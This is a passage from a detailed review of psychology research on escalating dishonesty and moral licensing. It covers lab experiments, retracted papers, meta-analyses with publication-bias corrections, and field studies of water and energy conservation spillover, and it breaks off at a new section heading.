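Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, gave each participant many chances to lie. Participants saw clear photographs of glass jars holding £15 to £35 in pennies and advised a partner, who saw a worse picture, how much money was in each jar. The partner was an actor, and participants believed he thought honest advice would benefit them both.

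In one block of 60 trials, participants earned more and the partner earned less if the partner guessed too high. In another, a high guess benefited them both, and in a third it benefited only the partner and cost the participant money. The researchers estimated the size of each lie by comparing the advice with what the same person said about the same jar when honesty paid best.

Participants exaggerated by about £7 on average when lying helped them and hurt the partner, and by about £13 when it helped both. In both cases the exaggeration grew over time. When lying would have cost them money, they were honest on average and stayed honest. In a second experiment with 25 people, lies grew when they benefited only the participant, but not when they benefited only the partner. Tiredness or a habit of naming ever larger sums can't easily explain this, because either should also have affected lies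 told for the partner.

The researchers also scanned the brains of 25 participants from the first experiment, focusing on the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. A lie of a given size produced a weaker response there later in the block than earlier. When the response per pound of exaggeration dropped from one trial to the next, the following lie tended to be larger. The current lie is part of both the predictor and the outcome in this analysis, which can create a false link. Garrett and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one person's brain data matched to another's behavior. The effect disappeared in more than 95% of the runs, so the overlap probably didn't produce the original link.

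Garrett's team didn't measure how people felt, and the amygdala is active for reasons other than guilt, so the results don't establish that people feel less bad about each new lie, though that is the natural interpretation. *The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016) described the growth in dishonesty as small and recommended measuring bodily arousal and asking participants about their own standards. In Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, the neuroscientist Tom Johnstone, who wasn't involved in the research, called for a replication with more participants.

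How participants are paid also seems to matter. Garrett's participants knew they would be paid for one trial chosen at random, so their winnings didn't accumulate. In *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of payment with accumulating pay over 20 rounds. Unethical behavior grew only when pay didn't accumulate. In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, which paid participants for every correct trial, dishonesty tended to fall over time, but this result was exploratory.

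People whose winnings add up may eventually feel that they have taken enough. In further studies by Wu and colleagues, dishonesty still grew under accumulating pay among participants who were dissatisfied with their earnings. But the researchers measured satisfaction rather than assigning it, so dissatisfied participants may have differed in other ways. Outside the laboratory, an embezzler keeps everything he steals, so his situation is closer to the one in which the growth in dishonesty disappeared.

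### Why many small lies are a different test

In the penny experiment, everyone could lie from the first trial, and the researchers compared each person's later lies with their earlier ones. Unlike the two-step experiments, it had no randomly assigned first act, and no group faced the temptation to lie only in the last 30 trials. The lies may therefore have grown because earlier lies made later ones easier, or because people gradually realized that nobody was checking. A cautious person might also have planned from the start to exaggerate a little, then more if nothing happened.

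The second act is also the same kind of act as the first. A larger lie about the next jar shows only that someone has become used to lying about jars, not that she would now steal or refuse to help a stranger, as she might if her view of her whole character had changed.

Finally, an effect too small to detect after one act may become noticeable after 60. If each lie made the next one a penny larger, a two-step experiment could not detect it, but the 60th lie in the block would be 59 pence larger than the first.

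Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, examined an even longer series to see whether people eventually stop deciding case by case and lie every time. In their pilot experiment, 36 students saw 100 patterns of dots and said whether more dots were on the left or the right. They earned 0.5 cents for answering "left" and 5 cents for "right", whether or not the answer was correct. On the 52 patterns with more dots on the left, they answered "right" 51% of the time, compared with 9% in an earlier round without pay.

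Reeck and Ariely counted a student as a continuous cheater if she gave the better-paid answer on every one of the last tenth of the trials on which lying paid, and on any other trials in between. Nineteen of the 36 students met this criterion. That tenth is only about five trials, and a student who lied at a constant rate of 90% would lie on all five 59% of the time (0.9⁵). But the unbroken runs began around trial 41 on average, which leaves about 30 chances to lie, and the same student would lie on all of those only about 4% of the time. So at least some students probably changed their behavior.

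The students also answered faster once they began lying every time, with response times falling from 0.66 to 0.39 seconds on patterns where lying paid. Reeck and Ariely infer that the students had stopped thinking about the right answer. Practice may also have made them quicker, although that wouldn't explain why they lied every time.

### Gradual and abrupt temptation

Random assignment can separate the effect of earlier temptations from the effect of time. Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) did this in four multi-round studies in *The slippery slope*. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one in which 73 students solved math problems over three rounds, checked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes let the researchers match each worksheet to the student's claims.

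| Group | Pay per correct answer, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | $0.25 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Abrupt | nothing | nothing | $2.50 |
| Constant | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

Students in the gradual group cheated at twice the rate of the other groups. Reeck and Ariely, describing the same research, emphasize that the gradual group cheated most in the final period, even though its incentive was then no larger than the abrupt group's.

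The constant group had a strong reason to cheat from the start, so if every lie made the next one easier, its members should have cheated at least as much as the gradual group. They cheated less, which suggests that the gradual increase mattered more than the number of chances to cheat. But with about 24 students per group, the study had 80% power only for effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger, so the doubling may be an overestimate.

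Welsh and colleagues attribute the effect to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the justifications that let people do wrong without condemning themselves. Students may excuse taking an extra quarter and then apply the same excuse to $2.50. The researchers measured such justifications just before the last chance to cheat and found more of them when the amounts had increased gradually. This mediation analysis is correlational, so people who were always going to cheat may also have been quicker to make excuses. Having participants think about outcomes they wanted to avoid reduced the cheating, but it may have done so by making them afraid of being caught.

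*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do it immediately than when they had already committed a minor form. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, the total cost of the bribes was the same either way, and the difference remained when participants earned real money.

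So far, experiments have found that small wrongs sometimes lead to larger ones and sometimes make them less likely. Differences between the tasks may explain the mixed results, though neither team tested this. The bribery game involved a few deliberate decisions, and a person who paid two bribes had to justify bribery twice, while someone who took a single large opportunity had to do so only once. Welsh's students could take slightly more in each round without ever obviously choosing to become cheats.

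### Withdrawn papers and the reliability of this field

Journals have retracted two papers that would have belonged in this section. In 2023, *Psychological Science* retracted a 2015 paper by Gino, Kouchaki and Galinsky, who had reported that people who remembered behaving inauthentically felt impure and became more willing to help others. In 2021, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a well-known 2012 paper about signing honesty pledges, after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data in one of its experiments. Dan Ariely, one of its five authors, has denied fabricating the data.

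Neither retraction involves an experiment described above, but Ariely also co-wrote the papers on the penny and dots experiments. Garrett collected the data for the penny experiment, and he and Tali Sharot analyzed them. Reeck and Ariely have posted the data and analysis code for their first three experiments.

Problems with this literature go beyond the retracted papers. *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* (Bartoš) analyzed 286 statistical results from 99 articles. Their pattern suggested that many studies were missing from the record and that a low proportion of the significant findings would replicate. In 11 of the 61 articles with more than one result, the results agreed with each other more closely than chance should allow. Selective reporting can cause this without fabrication. The small experiments on washing and gradual cheating therefore need independent replication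 before anyone relies on their estimates.

### Does a single lapse make someone worse?

The experiments give little support to the common belief that one lapse can turn someone into a worse person. In Ferguson and colleagues' pooled results, a first wrong act led to moderately more good behavior (g = 0.27) and no reliable increase in bad behavior under any conditions. The evidence that wrongdoing grows comes mainly from people who kept getting chances to repeat the same offense without being caught. Even among them, the growth depended on how the chances arrived and how the researchers paid them.

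The experiments can't rule out that a serious wrong changes someone. Unlike lying about pennies for an hour, betraying a friend or covering up a crime may force a person to keep lying or make her lose the company of honest people. The experiments also followed people for only minutes or hours. Even so, they suggest that an employer who discovers a first small theft should worry less about the employee's character than about leaving the cash drawer unchecked.

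The belief may persist because a lapse is good evidence of what someone is like, even if it doesn't change them. Suppose that one person in five lies 90% of the time when tempted, everyone else lies 10% of the time, and lying has no effect on later behavior. About 65% of the people who lie at the first temptation will lie at the next, compared with about 12% of those who tell the truth. An observer would see that people who lied the first time were about five times as likely to lie the second time, and could easily conclude that the first lie had corrupted them.

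## Meta-analyses and corrections for publication bias

Most of the experiments described so far were too small to settle much by themselves. A meta-analysis combines many studies into one average effect, giving more weight to larger studies because chance affects them less. The average depends on which studies the researchers include and how they allow for unpublished ones. For licensing, these choices have produced averages ranging from 0.32 to slightly below zero.

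### Two early averages of about 0.3

Blanken and colleagues' 2015 average of 0.31 came from 91 comparisons. In *Moral licensing: a culture-moderated meta-analysis*, Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017) averaged 106 effects and got 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.41). The second result is only a weak check on the first because the two meta-analyses share most of their studies.

Both teams included only studies, or conditions within studies, in which the original researchers had predicted licensing. Ferguson and colleagues object that no accepted theory justifies this rule. An experiment in which people did a good deed and then behaved better could count only if its researchers had expected them to behave worse. The rule also left out foot-in-the-door research, which has the same two-step design and usually finds consistency.

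Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, compared the two datasets and found several errors. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had entered one effect from the green shopping research twice, as 3.2 and 3.5, when it should have been about 0.5. In the earlier donation example, an effect of 3.2 would mean giving $32 less than a control group that gives only $12. The values were too large because the original paper had labeled standard errors as standard deviations. Both teams had also recorded the results of Blanken's three replications in the wrong direction.

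Kuper and Bott corrected these errors, removed studies that didn't test licensing from a person's own acts, and merged results that came from the same participants or shared a control group. That left 76 independent effects averaging 0.27, so the errors had not caused the overall result.

Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had also argued that publication bias couldn't explain their average effect. They calculated that it would take 4,531 missing studies with null results to make the average nonsignificant. This calculation, called the fail-safe N, assumes that the missing studies average zero. But if the true effect is zero and journals publish the studies that came out high by chance, the unpublished ones will average below zero, and it would take far fewer of them to make the average nonsignificant.

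### Differences between countries

Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch expected licensing to be stronger where people see morality as more central to who they are. In the surveys they cited, 57% of Thais, 40% of Americans and 13% of Germans said religion was important in their lives. The average effects they found were 0.51 in North America, 0.24 in Western Europe and −0.37 in South-East Asia. The negative effect means that people in South-East Asia behaved better after a good act, although their hypothesis seems to predict the most licensing there.

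All five South-East Asian effects came from a single sample of 111 people in Thailand, and one study can't establish how a whole region behaves, whatever its result. When Kuper and Bott merged the five into one effect, its confidence interval just included zero (−0.75 to 0.004).

The gap between North America and Europe involves many more studies, but it is hard to separate from publication bias. In Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch's list of studies, all 52 North American effects were published, compared with only 9 of the 44 European ones. Across the whole collection, published effects averaged 0.49 and unpublished effects 0.09. Comparing the two regions therefore largely means comparing published with unpublished work, and including both factors in one analysis can't fully separate them when they overlap this much.

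Rotella and colleagues, who used a larger and more recent collection of studies, found effects of 0.26 in North America and 0.15 in continental Europe, a difference that chance could explain. Their seven Asian effects averaged −0.36, but they advised against interpreting the pattern because so few studies came from outside North America and continental Europe. Laboratories in the same country also tend to use the same tasks, so differences in procedure may explain differences between countries.

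### Correcting for studies that are missing

Meta-analysts can't recover studies they never find, but they can estimate how much the gap has distorted the average. One method, PET-PEESE, compares small studies with large ones, as a funnel plot does, and fits a line to the results:

effect = b₀ + b₁ × SE

SE is a study's standard error. The slope, b₁, shows how much effects increase as studies become less precise. The intercept, b₀, is the predicted effect for a study so large that its standard error is zero, which researchers take as the corrected average. If b₀ differs reliably from zero, they refit the model with SE² in place of SE, because the SE version is more biased when there is a real effect.

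Kuper and Bott's line had a slope of 1.36 and an intercept of −0.05. The table shows the line's predictions for studies of different sizes.

| People per group | Standard error | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| No limit | 0 | −0.05 |

Small studies found substantial licensing, but the effect shrank as sample sizes increased. The corrected average has a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.16, which is consistent with a small licensing effect or with none.

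A selection model uses statistical significance instead of study size. The version that Kuper and Bott used estimates the average effect, how much the true effects vary, and how likely a nonsignificant study is to be published compared with a significant one.

For example, suppose that 1,000 researchers each test a true effect of 0.20 with 63 people per group. About 200 of them get a significant result, and those results average 0.45. The other 800 average 0.14. If journals publish all the significant studies but only one in four of the others, a meta-analyst will find 200 of each kind, with an overall average of just under 0.30. If she counts each nonsignificant study four times, she recovers the true value of 0.20. In practice she doesn't know how many studies are missing, so the model estimates this from the published results. If far fewer results fall just short of significance than a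 bell-shaped spread of effects would produce, the model gives the nonsignificant ones more weight.

This method gave a corrected average of 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29. The two methods' intervals overlapped between 0.06 and 0.16. But for the North American studies alone, PET-PEESE gave −0.13 and the selection model gave 0.31, and the intervals didn't overlap.

The methods can disagree because they look for different signs of missing studies. PET-PEESE treats any link between study size and effect size as a distortion, even if something other than publication bias caused it. For instance, researchers who expect a small effect may recruit more people. Kuper and Bott doubt that this happened, since nobody knew which licensing effects would be large. Small studies may also have taken place face to face more often, and large ones online. If licensing requires an audience, as Rotella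 and colleagues argue, PET-PEESE would remove a real difference between the two settings as though it were bias.

The selection model may correct too little. It assumes that publication depends on reaching the usual 5% threshold, but some licensing researchers used more lenient tests or treated results just short of the threshold as support. When Kuper and Bott moved the threshold to allow for this, the corrected average dropped to about 0.05 or less. They ran this analysis only after seeing that the methods disagreed, so it is suggestive at best. The model can also correct too little when studies measured two outcomes. Researchers may publish such a study because one outcome was significant, while the meta-analyst enters the average of the two. In Kuper and Bott's simulations of this situation, the corrected average was still too high.

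Research on ego depletion, the idea that exerting self-control leaves people with less of it, gives another reason to take the lower estimate seriously. A meta-analysis had found an average effect of 0.62, but PET-PEESE reduced this to an effect indistinguishable from zero, and two large replication projects then found no effect. This doesn't show that PET-PEESE is right about licensing, but Kuper and Bott's conclusion that the average effect is very small seems safe. It also fits Donnelly and colleagues' random sample of licensing experiments, in which most of the effects disappeared.

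### After a first good act

Ferguson and colleagues included experiments regardless of what the researchers had predicted, which removed the main bias in the earlier collections. They required random assignment and a control group that had done nothing moral, which excluded donut designs. Both acts had to take place in the same session, so that nothing else could happen between them. This excluded foot-in-the-door experiments like Freedman and Fraser's, in which the larger request came days or weeks later.

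Their dataset on first good acts has 217 effects from 31,242 participants. The average effect was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. But the true effects seemed to vary widely, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.31. If they follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −0.57 and 0.65, so some experiments may produce substantial licensing and others substantial consistency.

Ferguson and colleagues coded the experiments for features that might explain the variation. When they analyzed several features together, two still mattered: whether the second act was good or bad, and whether the study belonged to the foot-in-the-door tradition.

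| Second act | Effects | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, such as cheating | 67 | 0.24 | 0.15 to 0.33 |
| Good, in foot-in-the-door studies | 37 | −0.44 | −0.59 to −0.29 |
| Good, in other studies | 109 | 0.03 | — |

On these figures, a person who has just volunteered may be somewhat more likely to cheat but no less likely to donate. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that bad acts are more tempting than declining to donate because they bring a direct gain, whereas declining only saves money. People may therefore look harder for an excuse to cheat and find one in their earlier good deed. Ferguson and colleagues offered this explanation after seeing the results, and nobody has yet tested it by varying the size of the gain.

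The licensing result may not need a psychological explanation, because the average effect falls to about zero after correction for publication bias. PET-PEESE gave −0.04 (interval −0.26 to 0.18), and the selection model gave 0.004. Half of these studies had 80 participants or fewer, which gives them at most about 19% power to detect an effect of 0.24. Ferguson and colleagues caution that both methods can correct too much when studies are small and their true effects vary. They conclude that 0.24 is too high, but they don't conclude that the true effect is zero. The largest study in this group, the *Many Labs 3* replication of Monin and Miller's first experiment, found an effect of 0.15, so some experiments of this kind could have an effect even if the average is zero.

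The foot-in-the-door result held up better. The selection model's estimate was −0.47, and PET-PEESE found no reliable link between study size and effect size. But with only 37 effects, the slope was very uncertain (interval −1.80 to 1.36). The median study had 74 participants, which gives a standard error of about 0.23. A slope of −1.80 would account for 0.42 (1.80 × 0.23) of the 0.44 effect, so the test can't rule out that publication bias produced nearly all of it.

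All 58 unpublished effects in the collection were recent, and none came from foot-in-the-door research, where older unpublished work is much harder to trace. Ferguson and colleagues knew of no large, high-powered replication of the foot-in-the-door effect with prosocial requests. Licensing may look weaker than consistency partly because researchers have tested it more severely.

### What the averages imply for the theories

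Ferguson and colleagues also sorted the studies by what each theory predicts, and the results for the moral credits account were the reverse of its prediction. The account predicts no licensing when the second act is blatantly wrong and in the same domain as the first, but the average effect in those 22 cases was 0.25. In the other 132 cases, where the account predicts licensing, the average was −0.03.

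That test used their rule that all bad acts count as blatant, even the answers to the cement company question, which Monin and Miller had designed to be ambiguous. Ferguson and colleagues therefore recoded the bad acts by whether a person could give an innocent reason for them. The average effect was then close to zero in both groups. This removed the evidence of licensing where the theory predicts none, though only five effects were left in that group, and there was still no sign of licensing where the theory predicts it.

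The credentials account did no better. It predicts licensing when both acts share a domain and the second is ambiguous, but the 87 effects that met these conditions showed consistency instead, with an average of −0.16. The foot-in-the-door studies, in which both requests are for help, may explain this result, because the group probably includes most of them. If it includes all 37 foot-in-the-door effects, the other 50 average about 0.05, by a rough calculation that ignores study size. Those 50 would then give the credentials account no support, but they wouldn't show consistency either. With the recoded definition of ambiguity, the average was −0.06, which chance could explain.

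According to self-perception theory, performing a good act should lead to more consistency than imagining one. The raw averages seemed to fit this prediction, at −0.16 for performed acts and 0.17 for imagined ones, where negative values indicate consistency. But participants in foot-in-the-door studies always perform the first act, and the difference was no longer reliable once Ferguson and colleagues accounted for this. Licensing was also more common when the two acts came from different domains (0.17) than when they came from the same one (−0.06), but this difference disappeared after the same adjustment.

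Ferguson and colleagues also found no support for Effron and Conway's theory. The average effect was 0.04 in studies they classed as focusing people on the deed and −0.06 in those they classed as focusing people on their identity, and the difference was not reliable. Most studies in the first group had only asked people to perform or recall something, so some participants may have thought about their identity anyway. When Ferguson and colleagues kept only the studies that explicitly told people to think about consequences or progress, nine effects remained, with an average of −0.04.

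These results offer little support for any of the four theories, but they don't refute them either, because the coders may have misjudged how participants saw the acts.

### After a first bad act

The second collection has 132 effects from 14,443 participants. The average compensation effect of 0.27 mentioned earlier (interval 0.18 to 0.37) comes from the 113 effects with a good second act. When the second act was bad, the average was −0.02, so there was neither compensation nor negative consistency overall.

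That second average comes from only 18 effects, and its interval runs from −0.28 to 0.24, so there could still be a modest tendency for one wrong to lead to another. The collection also provides little evidence about repeated dishonesty, since it covers two-step experiments and not long series of chances to lie.

The evidence for compensation is considerably weaker after correction. For good second acts, PET-PEESE reduced the average from 0.27 to −0.01 (interval −0.23 to 0.21). The selection model reduced it to 0.12, with an interval that just includes zero. Funnel plots looked fairly symmetrical to Ferguson and colleagues, but statistical tests showed signs of missing studies. Only five of the 132 effects were unpublished. As with licensing, Ferguson and colleagues think 0.27 is too high but don't treat the corrected figures as the true effect.

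Some of the effects in this collection are also probably not moral compensation. About a third of the effects began with an omission, such as refusing to help. Many studies of refusal use a sales technique called door-in-the-face, in which someone asks for a favor so large that people say no and then asks for a smaller one. Refusing to give up every weekend for two years, for example, wouldn't make most people feel that they had done wrong. People often grant the smaller request, but this may be because the other person has given ground and it seems fair to do the same.

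The average compensation effect was almost identical after harmful acts (0.25) and failures to help (0.27). If guilt or a damaged self-image drove compensation, people should make greater amends for doing harm, since most people consider it worse than failing to help. Two different processes could produce effects of the same size, but the result doesn't support the moral credits account, in which larger debts require larger repayments.

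### Combining the corrections, and the effect of being watched

Kuper and Bott's two methods gave different results, and nobody can be sure which makes better assumptions about missing studies. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis removes the need to choose between them by fitting many models and averaging their estimates.

Rotella and colleagues used 36 models. Half assume an effect and half assume none. Within each half, some assume that the true effect varies between studies and some that it doesn't. Each of these four combinations comes with nine assumptions about publication bias: none, two based on study size as in PET-PEESE, and six selection models. The models that assume an effect start with the same total weight as those that assume none. Each model then gains or loses weight depending on how well it predicted the actual results.

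The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the results are under the models with an effect than under the models without one. A factor of 1 means the results are equally probable under both. If an effect and no effect each start with a probability of 50%, a factor of 9 raises the probability of an effect to 90%, because the odds become 9 to 1.

Rotella and colleagues collected 155 licensing effects from 115 studies with 21,770 participants. They excluded foot-in-the-door studies and conditions in which licensing theory predicted no effect, such as recalling a good deed from the distant past. About a quarter of the effects came from comparing a good first act with a bad one instead of a neutral control. Before any correction for publication bias, the average effect size was 0.21, or 0.15 when only comparisons with neutral controls were included.

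Two coders then rated how closely other people could observe each participant. "Explicit observation" meant that participants answered directly to an experimenter or knew that others would see their responses. "Some observation" meant that other people were present but not looking, as in a shared laboratory.

| Observation | Effects | Participants | Average | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
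| None | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Some | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Explicit | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Rotella and colleagues had predicted this pattern and registered the prediction in advance. Explicit observation still mattered after they controlled for whether a study was online and whether it was published. The coders knew the hypothesis, but they agreed closely in their ratings, and someone else extracted the statistical results.

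The corrected estimate of 0.51 is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.79. The lower end is zero because the models with no effect kept about 10% of the weight, more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at the bottom. The Bayes factor for an effect was 9.14, which Rotella and colleagues call moderate evidence. When they repeated the analysis with six other sets of starting assumptions, the estimates ranged from 0.22 to 0.47, and one of the six gave slightly more support to no effect.

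Some of the other Bayesian results differ between the paper's text and its table. For unobserved participants, the text gives a Bayes factor of 0.36 and the table gives 0.11. The table lists the probability of an effect as 26%, which fits a factor of 0.36 (0.26 / 0.74 ≈ 0.35) but not 0.11. Both factors favor no effect, though 0.36 is only weak evidence for that. For all the studies together, the text gives a factor of 1.37 and an estimate of −0.08, which would mean a slight tendency toward consistency, while the table gives 0.46 and −0.02. The text and table agree for observed participants, so these discrepancies don't affect the conclusion about them.

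### Where the two largest collections disagree

Ferguson and colleagues also examined audiences and found no clear difference. The average effect was 0.04 when participants had the same audience for both acts and −0.09 when experimenters made the acts seem to have separate audiences. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rotella and colleagues, who compared participants who were observed with participants who were not. Someone who answers two online questionnaires from the same research team has the same audience for both acts in Ferguson and colleagues' classification, but no observer in Rotella and colleagues'. If licensing depends on reputation, having the same audience should matter only when that audience is watching, and Ferguson and colleagues combined observed and unobserved participants. Their estimate of the difference was also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

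Rotella and colleagues found licensing both within the same domain (0.17) and across domains (0.23), while Ferguson and colleagues found it only across domains before adjusting for other differences between the studies. The results differ because Ferguson and colleagues' same-domain group includes foot-in-the-door studies, which pull the average toward consistency, and Rotella and colleagues' group doesn't. After the adjustments, neither team found that domain made a reliable difference.

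The two teams also attribute variation in licensing to different factors: Ferguson and colleagues to whether the second act is bad, and Rotella and colleagues to whether anyone is watching. Both could be right, or one factor could seem to matter only because it tends to occur with the other. For example, if experimenters who watched participants also tended to offer them a chance to do something bad, either team could have credited the wrong factor. Only 11 effects were measured under explicit observation, which is too few for any analysis to separate the two factors.

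This problem affects every comparison between studies. Researchers chose features such as an observer, an American sample or an immoral second act along with many others, rather than assigning them to studies at random. A difference between studies with and without an observer could therefore come from other features that also differ between them.

Study size could matter here, because the explicitly observed effects were measured with about 50 participants each on average, and the unobserved ones with about 220. Suppose that the true effect is 0.15 whether or not anyone is watching, and that only significant licensing results are published. Published studies with 50 participants would then show an average effect of about 0.68, compared with about 0.34 for those with 220, so being watched would wrongly appear to double the effect.

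This is an extreme case, because Rotella and colleagues included many unpublished effects and corrected for missing studies. But they had little data for the correction. Judging how much small studies exaggerate is easier with large ones for comparison, and few of the 11 effects, which had 546 participants in total, can have come from large studies. Rotella and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and that establishing a cause would take large, preregistered experiments.

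## Field experiments and records of daily life

Every experiment in Ferguson and colleagues' collection took place in a single session, so the averages can't show whether a good deed still affects behavior that evening or a month later. To find out, researchers have surveyed people throughout the day, hired workers for real jobs and read household meters. Most of the field experiments concern water and energy, because a meter records how much people use whether or not they want to look good.

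### A diary of moral acts

In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) recruited 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada and signaled their smartphones at five random times a day for three days. Each time, participants said whether in the past hour they had done something moral or immoral, been the target of such an act, or witnessed or heard about one. Of the 13,240 reports they sent back, 29% described a moral or immoral event.

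According to Pacific Standard's *Searching for Everyday Morality*, people who had done something good were about 4% more likely than average to do something bad later the same day, and about 5% less likely to do something good again. People who had benefited from somebody else's good deed were about 11% more likely to do good themselves.

The first pattern looks like the volunteer who walks past the charity collector, but nobody assigned the good deeds at random, so the pattern could have other causes. A woman who looks after her sick father in the morning may snap at her children in the evening because she is tired. Or she may have only one chance a day to help someone. If she takes it in the morning, her diary will show a good act followed by none, although her attitude to helping hasn't changed. Spending the day among other people can't explain why good acts became less common, because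 it should bring more occasions for both good and bad acts.

Participants also chose what to report. After describing a generous act, someone may not bother to mention holding a door open, and may find it easier to admit to a lie. The diary would then show licensing even if only the reporting had changed. The diary also has gaps, since five reports about the past hour cover at most five of the 12 hours between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. A good act that seems to come first may have followed a bad one that nobody recorded.

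### Saving water and using electricity

A field experiment can avoid many of these problems by exposing some households to a campaign and not others. But the researchers then control only who sees the campaign, not who does the good act it asks for. A change in some other behavior may therefore come from the campaign's message, even among people who ignored its request.

The best-known evidence of licensing from a field experiment comes from *For better or for worse?* (Tiefenbeck, Staake and colleagues, 2013). The researchers gave some residents of an apartment complex weekly feedback on their water use and also measured electricity use. Across 154 apartments, residents who received feedback used 6.0% less water but 5.6% more electricity than the control group. The researchers ruled out the money saved on water as the cause and considered the result consistent with moral licensing, but they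 called for more research on the psychological process. The study covered one complex, with about nine weekly electricity readings per apartment.

Licensing had a better chance of appearing in a larger experiment. Goette and Lim (2025), in *Testing for Spillovers in Resource Conservation*, studied about 2,200 residents of four university residences in Singapore for almost four months in 2021. They installed shower heads that recorded water use and, in randomly chosen bathrooms, also changed from green to yellow, orange and red as the water ran. Later they put up posters in some bathrooms showing how the residents' average use of water or air conditioning ranked against that of other bathrooms. The residents didn't know they were in an experiment.

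The colored lights reduced the water used per shower by 15.9%, and the posters about water reduced it by 3.5%. The lights barely affected air conditioning use, which rose by about one minute a day from an average of more than three and a half hours. Goette and Lim's standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from a 12-minute decrease to a 14-minute increase. Residents could adjust their use, since they ran the air conditioning about 13 minutes longer for each extra degree Celsius outdoors.

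An increase of 14 minutes, the most the Singapore result allows, would be 6.5% of average use. Tiefenbeck and colleagues found a 5.6% increase, but in all electricity. If air conditioning had made up half of that electricity and caused the whole increase, people would have had to use it about 11% more, which the Singapore result excludes. The residents in Singapore also saved more than twice as large a share of their water as the people in Tiefenbeck's study, so if larger good deeds earn larger credits, they should have had more license to use electricity.

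The posters also allowed a test of licensing because they told residents how their bathroom's water use ranked. Residents of a bathroom at the 90th percentile (low water use) then used 1.2 liters more per shower, while those at the 10th percentile used 3.9 liters less. Goette and Lim note that this fits both licensing and conformity, since people who learn that they use less than others may move toward the average. Conformity can't explain a change in air conditioning, because the posters gave no information about it. Residents with a good water ranking didn't use more air conditioning, and if anything they used slightly less (p < .10). However, the ranking was for a shared bathroom, so residents couldn't be sure that their own restraint had earned it.

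The posters about air conditioning had no detectable effect on its use, so the experiment can't show whether saving electricity would change how people use water.

Goetz, Mayr and Schubert (2024), in *One thing leads to another*, found positive spillover from a Swiss campaign that concerned only hot water. Energy use for room heating fell by 5.6% and was still lower a year later. An earlier version of the paper reports that households were also saving cold water in dishwashers and toilets several months after the campaign. NRP 73's *Sustainable consumer behaviour*, a summary of a Swiss research program, reports that the experiment covered 782 apartment buildings and that the program's studies found no negative spillover overall.

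Two other experiments that Goette and Lim review also give little support to licensing. Jessoe and colleagues reported in 2021 that a campaign to save water also reduced summer energy use. The same year, Carlsson and colleagues reported that another water campaign reduced energy use only among households that were already efficient with water, which on the credits account had the most reason to feel that they had done their share.

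### Pooled results on environmental behavior

In meta-analyses of environmental spillover, a positive effect means greener later behavior, so the signs are the reverse of those in the licensing studies. The table compares *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) with a larger meta-analysis, *More green than gray?* (Geiger, Brick and colleagues, 2021). The intervals for the second are credible intervals, which contain the true average with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right.

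| Later outcome | Maki and colleagues | Geiger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions to act | 0.17 | 0.15 (−0.01 to 0.31) |
| Behavior | −0.03 | 0.01 (−0.13 to 0.16) |
| Support for environmental policy | −0.01 | not included |

After a successful campaign, people seem slightly more willing to do something else for the environment but no more likely to do it, perhaps because stating an intention is easier than acting on it. The policy result gives no sign that, on average, people who act in private then feel they have done enough and oppose public measures.

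In these studies, "behavior" often means what people said they did. Of the 110 behavioral effects that Geiger and colleagues collected before combining related ones, 91 relied on self-reports and only 19 on objective measures. They also warn that the studies had a median power of 5.0% to detect spillover on behavior. This is less serious than it sounds, because they assumed a true effect of 0.01, which is too small for any ordinary study to detect. With an effect that close to zero, power is about the same as the 5% false positive rate.

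They also compared settings, combining intentions and behavior. The average effect was −0.08 in the laboratory, 0.04 online and 0.07 in the field, and they found moderate to strong evidence against a difference between settings. Field studies therefore don't seem to show a strong effect that laboratory studies missed, but the true effects varied considerably between studies.

The reasons a campaign gives may explain part of this variation. Campaigns that appealed to environmental or other moral goals had an average effect of 0.15, compared with −0.08 for those that appealed to personal gain. This fits self-perception theory, since people who save electricity for the money learn little about their values. Campaigns that combined both appeals had the largest average, 0.39, which is harder to explain. But that average comes from only six effects, one of which is 2.76, from 86 people. The simple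 average of the other five is about 0.13.

The largest study in the collection, with 17,636 people, examined a charge on single-use plastic bags and found almost no spillover to other behavior (0.03). A charge gives shoppers an obvious outside reason to stop using the bags, so both self-perception and dissonance theory would predict little spillover.

Karmarkar and Bollinger (2015) found in purchase records from a California grocery store that shoppers who chose to bring their own bags bought more organic food and more indulgent food. The organic food suggests consistency, and the treats suggest that shoppers were rewarding themselves, although buying a treat isn't really immoral. People may be more likely to remember their bags when they have planned a big shopping trip, so the bags may not have caused either kind of purchase.

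### When the employer does the good deed

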